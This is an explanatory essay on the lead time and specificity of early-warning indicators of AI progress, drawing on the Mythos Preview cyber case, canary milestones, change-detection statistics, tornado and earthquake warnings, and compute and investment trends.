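# Lead time and specificity in early-warning indicators of AI progress

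## What lead time and specificity mean for a warning about AI

Early-warning indicators of AI progress are quantities or observations that people watch because they may change before AI systems gain some worrying ability. Examples include the amount of computing power that developers buy and scores on tests of hacking skill. A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to respond, for instance by repairing software, training staff or passing a law. Good indicators are scarce. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still lists real-time signs of rapid capability gains among the things that forecasters lack.

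A warning's value depends largely on its lead time, meaning how long before the event it comes, and its specificity, meaning how closely it is associated with one particular event. Both terms are also used loosely in everyday speech, which makes it easy to claim advance notice that nobody had.

### Indicator, signal, event

An event is what the warning is about, and it must be defined precisely enough that two observers would give it the same date. A signal is an indicator crossing a threshold that the observer set in advance. Lead time is the date of the event minus the date the signal became public, so it is negative if the signal became public after the event. Usable lead time is lead time minus the time people need to recognise the signal and respond.

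In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting values, and tried to forecast when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. The event was the first time a model's score on copying repeated sequences passed a fixed level and held it for two checks in a row. One indicator was an internal component that attends to the preceding token (roughly, the preceding word), which forms before induction does. This indicator crossed its threshold a median of 975 training steps before the event, about 15% of the training run. The other was training loss, the model's overall prediction error. With the threshold chosen as favourably as possible, loss ranked the 30 models by arrival time exactly as well as the component did (a rank correlation of 0.977 in both cases),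 but its median lead was only 50 steps. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the component gives advance warning while loss detects the event roughly as it happens.

Howe's paper is a single-author preprint about two-layer models and a capability whose precursor researchers already knew. Its numbers are weak evidence about large commercial systems. Its method of measuring lead time and specificity carries over reasonably well, but outside such experiments someone also has to decide what counts as the event.

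### One capability, four events

One example is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in software without human help. Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from the American company Anthropic, is a convenient case because several dates in its development and release are public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic published the card on 7 April and, citing these abilities, offered the model only to a limited group of partners for defensive work.

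The date of wide availability is harder to determine. The obvious candidate is the release of the first comparable open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Drew Dennison of the security firm Semgrep said in July, in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had beaten Anthropic's coding agent at detecting one common class of flaw. He added that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working exploit. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that the next version, GLM-5.3, crossed the Mythos threshold. Its weights had been public for over a month when he first argued this, some weeks before the end of October, so it was released around September or a little earlier.

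Other measurements fit that reading less well. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. The security company Hacktron ran a narrower test of whether models could adapt one known exploit to a new target. Frontier models (the most advanced ones) did so in hours, while the open models in the test failed. Whether the capability is "widely available" depends on which of these measurements one takes as the criterion.

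Harm is even harder to warn about. In October 2026 there was a run of serious security incidents that practitioners nicknamed Black October. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes two critical flaws in PHP, which reportedly runs around 70% of websites. Security teams found the flaws with the help of AI, and the PHP Foundation announced them on 21 October. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* dates the first recorded attempt to use the flaws to 17 October, before the announcement, and a report of 24 compromised firewalls to 26 October. The investigators saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' machines but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

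The lead times below are calculated from the dates above, taking the publication of the system card on 7 April as the signal.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Lead time of a signal on 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| The capability exists in the laboratory | 24 February at the latest | −42 days or worse |
| The developer releases it, to selected partners | 7 April | none |
| It is widely available | about September, on Lambert's reading | about 5 months |
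| It causes harm | 26 October, if AI had a part in the firewall attacks | about 6½ months |

The same document was therefore six weeks late or six months early, depending on which event it is measured against. An earlier warning would add the same number of days to the lead time in every row. For example, a warning on 1 January would have come 54 days before internal use and 298 days before the report on the firewalls.

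Which row matters depends on the worry. A hospital with old software needs warning of wide availability or of harm. Someone who fears that a company will use its own models to speed up AI research needs warning of the first row, where public signals are weakest. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, reports a related point from Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. She notes that companies usually announce test scores when they release a model, so they could have made large gains that nobody outside has seen. She proposes that they publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

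A lead time means almost nothing unless the event it is measured to is stated, because choosing a later event makes the indicator look better. Someone who wants a test to look prescient can count from its publication to the first serious damage, and the longer the damage takes to arrive, the better the test looks.

### Two things that "specific" can mean

In everyday speech, a "specific" warning can mean one that seldom appears without the event, or one that states narrowly what will happen and when. A warning can be specific in one sense but not the other. For example, "A new model will pass this exam in March" is narrow but may be wrong most of the time. A planner can't use "AI will become more capable", although it is almost never wrong, because it doesn't state which capabilities will improve or when.

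Statisticians use "specificity" for the first quality only. They define it as the share of cases without the event in which the indicator gave no warning, which equals one minus the false-positive rate. Howe's false-alarm rate is that false-positive rate, measured as the fraction of training runs that set off the alarm among those in which the capability never arrived.

Even when an indicator has high specificity, most of its signals can be false if periods without the event are much more common than periods with it. Suppose someone watches an indicator over 100 separate three-month periods. The event follows in 10 of them, and the indicator signals in 8 of those 10. It also signals in 9 of the other 90, so its specificity is 81 out of 90, or 90%, and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Yet 9 of its 17 signals, slightly more than half, are false. An official who has just seen a signal wants to know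 this proportion, but can't work it out from specificity alone.

An indicator's false-alarm rate also depends on the setting. Howe blocked induction in 10 runs on his first artificial language by removing the repetition it needs from the training data, and the internal component gave no false alarms. He then built a second language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without induction. The same indicator, with the same threshold, gave a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs on that language.

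Experimenters can set up runs in which a capability never arrives, but forecasters of real AI progress cannot, and most capabilities that people worry about may well arrive eventually. A warning is therefore a false alarm only if it gave a deadline and the event did not happen by then. This connects the two meanings of specificity, because forecasters can count false alarms only when warnings are precise enough to be proved wrong.

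Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos differ in how specific they are. Its launch announcement, which Lambert quotes, predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". That prediction has no deadline, so it can't be shown to be wrong by any particular date. According to SC Media, the company has also said that it expects many other companies to develop Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. This prediction has a deadline, though people could disagree about which models count as "Mythos-class". Sceptics have also made imprecise claims. Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos become an open-weight model in April. After the October incidents he largely stood by this, though nervously, and conceded that he should have specified what "fine" meant.

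### The main signals and the usual claim about them

Compute trends are the most indirect of the main signals. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, and developers must order the chips, buildings and electricity for it well in advance. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes very roughly half a year. "Lead time" in that paper means the wait for delivery, as it does in purchasing.

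Task-horizon extrapolation tracks what models can do more closely. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. If horizons double at a steady rate, extending the trend gives a date when models should manage tasks of a day or a month. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that horizons for cyber tasks doubled every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. Going from one-hour to sixteen-hour tasks takes four doublings, which is 32 months at the first rate and about 19 at the second.

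Pre-release evaluations test a finished or nearly finished model before anyone outside the developer can use it. Some developers design these evaluations to give early warning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's plan for "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold. A model that reaches the threshold may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. The developer can therefore expect an alert to give at most roughly the time between rounds as notice, and may get much less. The public gets that notice only if the developer publishes the result.

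The usual claim is that compute trends give years of notice, task-horizon extrapolation a year or more, and pre-release evaluations months. This is plausible but still needs to be tested. Buying chips accounts for only half a year, so years of notice from compute would have to come from construction, which takes longer, or from extending the trend itself. A fair test would also need to measure each indicator's lead time to the same event. In the Mythos case, changing the event from internal use to the report of harm changed the lead time by eight months, about the difference between "months" and "a year or more".

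### Canaries

The systematic search for early signs of AI progress started from the order in which capabilities arrive. In 2020 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, urged people to identify "canaries" for advanced AI, named after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. In a workshop paper that year, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone proposed a method for finding them. They were dissatisfied with two kinds of earlier work. Survey researchers asked experts when machines would match people, but got widely differing dates and learned little about what to look for beforehand. Others tracked current progress in detail without identifying which parts mattered most.

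A canary, in the paper's sense, is a milestone that underpins several others, so progress on it makes a run of further advances more likely. Finding one begins with expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists. The paper recommends asking them only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher has no special insight into how to reach human-level AI, but can describe where today's methods fail, and overcoming each failure becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a causal map, with an arrow from milestone A to milestone B wherever progress on A should help with B. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the canaries.

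The event in the first trial was high-level machine intelligence, which Cremer and Whittlestone define as AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive abilities that economically relevant work requires. They drew on interviews with 25 experts, nine in machine learning and the rest in fields from neuroscience to animal cognition. The interviews included questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do, and the answers yielded 34 milestones, some nearly identical. The two researchers then drew the map themselves, skipping the step in which a group of experts draws it, and put no weights on the arrows. They call the results preliminary.

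The map produced two candidates, symbol-like representations and flexible memory. Symbol-like representations are abstract, discrete encodings of the input, which the map linked to grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory. Flexible memory is the ability to store, recognise and re-use knowledge. Each of its links on the map had its own justification. For instance, a system that learns continually from changing data must be able to retrieve and revise what it stored before. A year later, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) added a third candidate, the ability to posit things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. It also widened the definition to include bottlenecks, which are single milestones that block the way to an important later one.

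None of the three is a complete indicator in the strict sense. Tests for canaries were left to later work, so there is no threshold that would show when the signal had come. Language models have since become good at grammar and much better at mathematics, both of which the map places downstream of symbol-like representations, but it is hard to see how someone with the map in 2020 could have used it to predict when. The map's arrows also don't show how long it takes to get from one milestone to the next. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that the whole idea assumes some delay between milestones, and that in some cases a canary could lead to very rapid progress on whatever follows.

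They argue that, as a precaution, it is better to devote slightly too many resources to watching canaries that turn out to be false alarms than to miss an important change, so the bar for calling something a canary should perhaps be low. They grant that a mistaken canary can waste resources and distract from more important problems, and that a good map of milestones might speed up the research it was meant to monitor. They do not quantify any of these drawbacks.

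## Why fewer false alarms cost warning time

Cremer and Whittlestone advise setting a low bar for canaries, which gives earlier notice but more false alarms. Statisticians have studied this tradeoff since at least the 1950s, under the name quickest change detection. They found that, for a given stream of data, fewer false alarms mean a longer wait for true ones, and they worked out how much longer.

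*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the subject to factory quality control. An observer takes a series of measurements whose behaviour changes at some unknown moment, such as when a machine develops a fault, and wants to announce the change as soon as possible. An announcement before the change is a false alarm. The mean time to false alarm is the average time a procedure runs before raising an alarm if no change ever occurs. The detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm.

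Any delay in detecting a change shortens the lead time by the same amount. If an indicator starts to behave differently ten months before an event, and observers need three months of data to be confident of the change, the warning has a lead time of seven months.

### Adding up the evidence

The basic tool is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the change has happened divided by its probability if it hasn't. Taking the logarithm of each ratio lets the observer add up the evidence from successive observations. A positive logarithm favours a change, and a negative one favours no change.

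Suppose the measurements average 0 before the change and 1 after it, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The log-likelihood ratio of an observation x is then x − 0.5. It averages −0.5 before the change and +0.5 after it.

The earliest procedure, Shewhart's control chart, compares each observation separately with a limit. It can take very long to notice a small but lasting shift, because it ignores everything that came before. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead, a method now known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum":

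new total = max(0, old total + log-likelihood ratio of the new observation)

The total resets to zero whenever it would go negative. Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, and the observer would not detect a real change until it had offset that total. The observer raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

In this invented example the change comes after the fifth observation.

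| Observation | Value | Log-likelihood ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 6 (after the change) | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.9 |

With a threshold of 2.3, the alarm comes at observation 8, the third after the change, while a threshold of 4.6 delays it until observation 12, the seventh. A threshold of 0.5 would have produced a false alarm at observation 3.

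### How long the wait is

The delay depends on how much evidence each observation provides. Statisticians measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change. For a shift of one standard deviation it is 0.5, so the running total climbs by about 0.5 per observation, and the number of observations it needs to reach the threshold is roughly the threshold divided by 0.5.

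The threshold in turn depends on how many false alarms the observer will tolerate. When nothing has changed, the chance that random noise pushes the total up to a given height shrinks exponentially with that height. To hold false alarms to about one in every T observations, the observer needs a threshold of about the natural logarithm of T. Together these give:

delay ≈ ln(mean time to false alarm) ÷ divergence

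*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is also the shortest delay any procedure can achieve, in the limit where false alarms become very rare. CUSUM achieves that minimum, so a better way of processing the same data can't remove the trade-off.

For the shift of one standard deviation, allowing one false alarm per 10 observations gives a delay of 2.3 ÷ 0.5, or about 4.6 observations. Allowing one per 100 gives about 9.2. The formula somewhat overstates the delay at false-alarm rates this high, because it is exact only in the limit as false alarms become rare. The more dependable result is that each further tenfold cut in false alarms adds roughly the same number of observations to the delay.

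The size of the shift matters even more. For measurements like these, the divergence is half the square of the shift in standard deviations. A shift of two standard deviations has a divergence of 2, which reduces the delay at one false alarm per 100 observations to about 2.3 observations. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation has a divergence of only 0.005.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a shift of that last size, which begins at observation 500 and is too small to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have been faster, but it gives a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay was luckily short, because the formula gives a typical delay in the hundreds of observations for a shift this small. Veeravalli and Banerjee ran a related procedure on a shift of the same size, and it took about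 500 observations to detect it.

### When the observations are model releases

Important AI models come out a few times a year, whereas a factory sensor may take thousands of readings a day. Suppose one informative release arrives every two months and a change in the pace of progress shifts the measurements by one standard deviation. An observer who accepts a false alarm about every 20 months would detect the change after about nine months. One who accepts a false alarm only every 17 years would need about 18 months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about fifteenfold while the second observer waited.

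More frequent testing would help, but only if each test adds new information. Twenty benchmark scores for one model share that model's peculiarities, so they provide much less evidence than scores for twenty models. Reducing the noise in each measurement can help more. Halving the noise makes the same change twice as large in standard deviations, which quadruples its divergence and cuts the delay to a quarter.

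The theory also assumes that the observer knows how the measurements behave before and after the change, which nobody knows for AI progress. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, prove guarantees for the case where both averages are unknown, but their method needs data from before the change to learn how the measurements normally behave. For a shift of one standard deviation, a total of 1,000 observations and a 10% chance of any false alarm, their formula requires about 940 observations from before the change. That is far more than the number of frontier models ever released, although the guarantee is conservative and a method that assumes more about the data could need fewer observations.

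Huang and Veeravalli also limit the chance of any false alarm before a fixed date, which suits an official who must avoid even one during a term of office. The minimum delay then grows with the logarithm of the length of the monitoring period and the logarithm of one over the permitted chance. With a fixed threshold, a false alarm becomes practically certain if monitoring lasts long enough, so they let the threshold rise slowly over time.

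### How often an alarm is right

Longer waits may be worthwhile because most alarms about rare events are false. Suppose an event occurs in 5% of periods and an indicator has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it signals in 90% of the periods when the event is coming. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 have the event, and the indicator signals in 45 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it also signals in 95 of the other 950, so only 45 of its 140 signals (32%) are correct. If the false-alarm rate falls to 2%, it gives 45 true signals and 19 false ones, so 70% are correct.

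That improvement requires more observations. Suppose the observer averages several observations before deciding, and that the average shifts by one standard deviation when the event is coming. Catching 90% of events takes about 7 observations with a 10% false-alarm rate and about 11 with a 2% rate. If each observation comes from a new release, and releases are two months apart, making the alarm right 70% of the time instead of 32% would delay it by roughly nine months.

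Other evidence can sometimes make an alarm more trustworthy without the wait for a more specific indicator. If that evidence has already raised the probability of the event from 5% to 20%, alarms from the indicator with the 10% false-alarm rate are correct 69% of the time. A mediocre indicator is therefore more useful when there are already independent reasons to worry.

### Detecting an acceleration in AI progress

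*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested how quickly observers could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They treated each score as depending on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which put all the models on one scale even if they had taken different tests.

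They then generated artificial data in which capabilities suddenly began to improve faster. Their detector fitted two straight lines to the capabilities of the top models over time, estimated the breakpoint from the data, and signalled an acceleration if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first. When noise was moderate and the acceleration affected every model, the detector caught a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months.

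Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, although the formula above suggests that larger changes should be much easier to detect. This is possibly because the two trends start from the same point, so even a very large change in slope takes time to show in the data.

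The detector also often signalled an acceleration in artificial data that had none. Its false-positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If a real acceleration occurred in 5% of periods, only about 12% of signals would be correct at the average false-positive rate, even if the detector never missed an acceleration. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it as a prompt for further investigation. They call the method ad hoc and suggest that techniques from sequential testing, the field to which CUSUM belongs, might make it more specific.

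On real data, the detector found a break in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This acceleration of 1.95 times was below the threshold of 2, so the detector would have given no signal. A threshold of 1.9 would have caught it, but would also have produced more false alarms at other times. The two-to-three-month figure comes only from the artificial data. The real-data result was a retrospective fit, which doesn't show how soon someone watching in 2024 would have noticed the acceleration.

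Even prompt detection of an acceleration may give late warning of the event people fear. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses a safety threshold based on the rate of progress, meant to show when AI is speeding up its own development. The paper notes that such a threshold is backward-looking, because it measures gains made before the new model could help with research. Once the model can help, progress may be faster still.

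### Tornado warnings after 2011

Tornado warnings are numerous enough to show what happens when forecasters change their threshold for issuing them, while past warnings about AI are too few. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examined American warnings from 1986 to 2016. After several severe tornadoes struck in the spring of 2011, including one that hit Joplin, Missouri, reports called for fewer false alarms, and warning performance changed abruptly in 2012.

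The false-alarm ratio fell. This is the share of warnings with no tornado, which is different from the false-alarm rate. Forecasters also gave less notice. The average lead time for tornadoes they warned of in advance fell from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016. The share of tornadoes they warned of in advance fell from about two-thirds to about half. If tornadoes without advance warning count as zero minutes, the average lead time fell from roughly 12 minutes to roughly 8.

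Brooks and Correia used a model to distinguish a change in forecasters' warning threshold from a loss of skill. In the model, a forecaster weighs the evidence for a tornado and issues a warning if it exceeds the threshold. Skill is how well the evidence tends to distinguish cases where a tornado is coming from cases where one isn't. After 2012, hits and false alarms changed as the model predicts when the threshold rises and skill stays constant. The weakest tornadoes accounted for most of the loss in advance warnings. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, where forecasters faced no similar pressure to cut false alarms, showed little or no change.

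The evidence for a trade-off is good, but its size is less certain. The Weather Service also shortened its default warning from 45 to 30 minutes, which contributed to the fall in lead time and in the share of tornadoes warned of in advance. Estimating skill requires counting the times forecasters considered a warning and no tornado came, which nobody records, so Brooks and Correia assume that tornadoes make up a tenth of all cases considered. They say a different figure would change the quantities but not the pattern.

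### Waiting for an earthquake to grow

In earthquake warning, the trade-off appears even when forecasters don't change their habits. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, modelled an ideal system that instantly and perfectly measures an earthquake's location and current size. It can't determine the earthquake's final size, because large and small earthquakes appear to start the same way. The system can therefore predict strong shaking at a distant city only after the earthquake has grown or moved closer.

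In one of their scenarios, a magnitude 8 earthquake begins off the coast of northern California and travels down the San Andreas fault towards San Francisco. A user there chooses how much expected shaking should trigger an alert, expressed as a percentage of the acceleration due to gravity. Shaking is light at 2% and very strong at 20%.

Minson and colleagues measure warning time from each alert to the arrival of the level of shaking that triggered it. The last column below instead gives the time from each alert to the same event, the arrival of 20% shaking about 75 seconds after the earthquake starts. These values are calculated from the times in their scenario.

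| Alert threshold | Alert issued after | Warning before that level arrives | Warning before 20% shaking arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 s | 48 s | about 55 s |
| 5% | 38 s | 33 s | about 37 s |
| 10% | 54 s | 19 s | about 21 s |
| 20% | 67 s | 8 s | 8 s |

A user who fears only very strong shaking can therefore get nearly a minute's notice by accepting alerts at 2%. Most of those alerts will be unnecessary, because most earthquakes that reach this point stop growing. Real systems would also lose some of the warning time to detection and transmission. If these take 2 seconds and the user needs 3 seconds to act, the 8-second warning leaves 3 seconds to spare.

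A follow-up, *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy* (Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues, 2019), also allowed for errors in the predicted shaking. It found that alerting when the expected shaking was well below the damaging level gave many false alerts but the fewest missed ones, and the best overall performance. That conclusion depends on false alerts causing fairly small losses. A train operator can slow the trains and then resume service, but stopping an AI training run might cost much more. A developer that sets an alert threshold for a dangerous capability must likewise choose between earlier alerts and fewer false ones.

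### Changing the indicator instead of the threshold

The trade-off is strict only when the data stay the same. Better data can reduce both false alarms and delay, as tornado forecasting shows. Starting in the early 1990s, forecasters became better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones, probably because of a new radar network. By the early 2000s, the share of tornadoes they warned of in advance had risen from a quarter to about two-thirds, while the false-alarm ratio slowly fell and lead times held steady.

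Howe's experiment on small language models compares two indicators of one event more directly. The internal component gave a median of 975 steps' notice of induction, and training loss gave 50. Loss is an average over everything a model predicts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, explains that this average can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly, because each ability affects only part of the data. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence that nothing has changed. The internal component forms earlier and is much more closely connected to induction.

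Howe blocked induction in 10 runs by removing repetition, and he also trained 5 models with only one layer, which makes this form of induction impossible. The internal component gave no false alarms in either group. Before the next runs, he predicted that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the component crossed its threshold. The prediction was right for all 10 new runs of a wider model with less repetitive text, and for 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language.

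The lead time was less stable than those results suggest. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the gap between signal and event 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, the signal came at a median of 84% of the way to the event. Howe noticed this proportion only afterwards, but forecasts based on it were then correct in all 5 runs of a further test he had specified beforehand. If the pattern holds more widely, faster development would proportionally shorten the warning time from this kind of signal.

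The component gave false alarms again in the language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons. Howe removed them by also requiring a simultaneous early improvement in the model's ability to copy repeated text. The combined indicator gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs and a median lead of 1,900 steps in the others. This shows that an extra requirement can remove false alarms and still leave substantial notice. The longer lead doesn't show that the combination works earlier, because models took longer to learn induction in that language.

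Zero false alarms in a small number of runs is also weak evidence that the true false-alarm rate is low. Across all the experiments, the suitable indicator for each language gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate of nearly 9%. If the event occurred in 5% of cases, little more than a third of the alarms from an indicator with that rate would be correct.

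Another part of Howe's work suggests that suppressing false alarms can shorten the warning an indicator gives when training methods change. He studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Under ordinary training, a forecaster that combined several measurements to keep false alarms low gave 10,400 steps of notice. When he altered the training method, its lead collapsed, because the measurements that had suppressed false alarms no longer followed their usual pattern. A simpler indicator, more prone to false alarms in other settings, still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps. AI developers change their training methods often, so an indicator that has been reliable for years could fail just when a new method speeds up progress.

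It is unclear whether large AI systems have comparable early indicators. Researchers knew which component to watch for induction, but they don't know what to watch for most of the capabilities that people worry about. Howe also needed many runs, whereas a developer usually trains a frontier model once. In three published model families, the component again formed before induction. But five sets of models in one family, all trained with similar settings, acquired induction after the same amount of text, so they couldn't show whether the component predicts differences between runs.

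Without known precursors, people outside AI developers mostly have to choose among broader indicators, such as spending on chips or scores on tests. Earlier indicators tend to give more false alarms, because more can happen between the signal and the event and because extrapolations get less accurate the further ahead they go. For example, a company can order chips and then use them to serve customers instead of training a larger model. Testing the finished model removes that uncertainty, but most of the warning time has passed by then.

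## Compute and investment: signals that come years ahead

Developers' orders for chips, buildings and electricity are among the earliest public signs of AI progress, but several steps separate them from any harm. A developer fills a data centre with chips and trains a model there. The model makes fewer prediction errors than its predecessors, scores higher on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and perhaps gains a dangerous capability, which someone may then use to do damage. Each step adds to the warning time, but it also depends on things other than the step before it, which makes the signal less specific.

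### How long each step takes

The largest commitments come earliest. Epoch AI estimates that a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build, a very large data centre or power plant two to three, and an ordinary large data centre one to two. Its rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in a developer's investment adds about a year.

Builders differ greatly in speed. xAI finished Colossus, a data centre with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a page updated in November 2026, puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites, compared with the two to three years above.

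A site's opening date also depends on what counts as open. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would start its first phase in March 2026 and reach full operation in September 2027. It forecast that the first phase of Meta's Hyperion site would start in January 2028, but Epoch's lead-time estimates put the Hyperion cluster in late 2029 or 2030.

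The table combines these estimates with the dates given earlier for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

| Step | Typical delay | Dated case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering chips to receiving them | about 6 months | none with firm dates |
| Starting construction to a working site | 1 to 2 years | Crusoe's campus in Abilene, Texas: 1.2 gigawatts planned for 2026, two years after construction began |
| Starting a large training run to a finished model | several months | none with firm dates |
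| Internal use to release | weeks | Mythos Preview: 24 February to 7 April 2026 |
| Release to harm | months | 7 April to 26 October 2026, if AI had a part in the firewall attacks |

If training takes three to six months, construction starts about 15 to 30 months before a capability appears in the laboratory and about two to three years before harm. These figures are only illustrative, because they combine delays from different companies and assume that the model needs the new site. Construction gives no warning if a developer trains on chips it already owns, and if a developer builds as fast as xAI did, the warning is about a year shorter than the middle of the range.

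### What each step costs in specificity

Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, has a result that applies to chains like this. Call chip orders X, the size of the training run Y and the model's test scores Z, and suppose that chip orders affect test scores only through the training run. The data processing inequality then states:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here the mutual information, I(X; Y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing X. Chip orders therefore provide at most as much information about test scores as they do about the training run. If an observer can't tell how many of the new chips a developer will use for training, no later step can recover that information.

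This loss can build up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a chain has four links, each a straight-line relationship with a correlation of 0.8 and its own independent random influences. The correlation from end to end is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the first quantity accounts for about 17% (the square of 0.41) of the variation in the last. Knowing the first quantity exactly would reduce the typical error in forecasting the last by only about 9%. The chain from chip orders to harm has six links. If each had a correlation of 0.8, the correlation from end to end would be about 0.26, and chip orders would account for about 7% of the variation in harm.

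Real chains don't fit the assumption perfectly. Developers also use their chips to run finished models, so a larger stock of chips can increase the potential for harm even if test scores stay the same. The inequality also limits only what an observer can learn from chip orders alone, and an observer can combine them with other evidence, such as test results.

### From spending to training runs

Spending buys a fairly predictable amount of computing capacity. Epoch AI's guide to data centres puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion that year on capital projects of all kinds.

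The research organisation RAND, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, rates compute trends and capital investment as highly robust signals. The rating reflects how consistent and independent the signals are, but doesn't measure how well they predict dates. RAND also warns that the companies with the largest investments often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending doesn't independently confirm their predictions. A company may also invest mainly because it fears falling behind a competitor.

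It is harder to infer the size of a training run from computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, not for final training runs or serving customers. Counting OpenAI's chips would therefore have given an outsider only a loose upper limit on the size of its next training run.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how misleading this link can be. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ operations to follow this pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, and still did better on many useful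 tasks, including coding.

Epoch's explanation depends on the difference between pre-training, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, and post-training, in which it learns to do particular things well, such as following instructions. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods for reasoning then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's example, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need about $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and it was under pressure from competitors.

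GPT-5 fits a broader pattern. Epoch notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the same period. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform smaller models from competitors.

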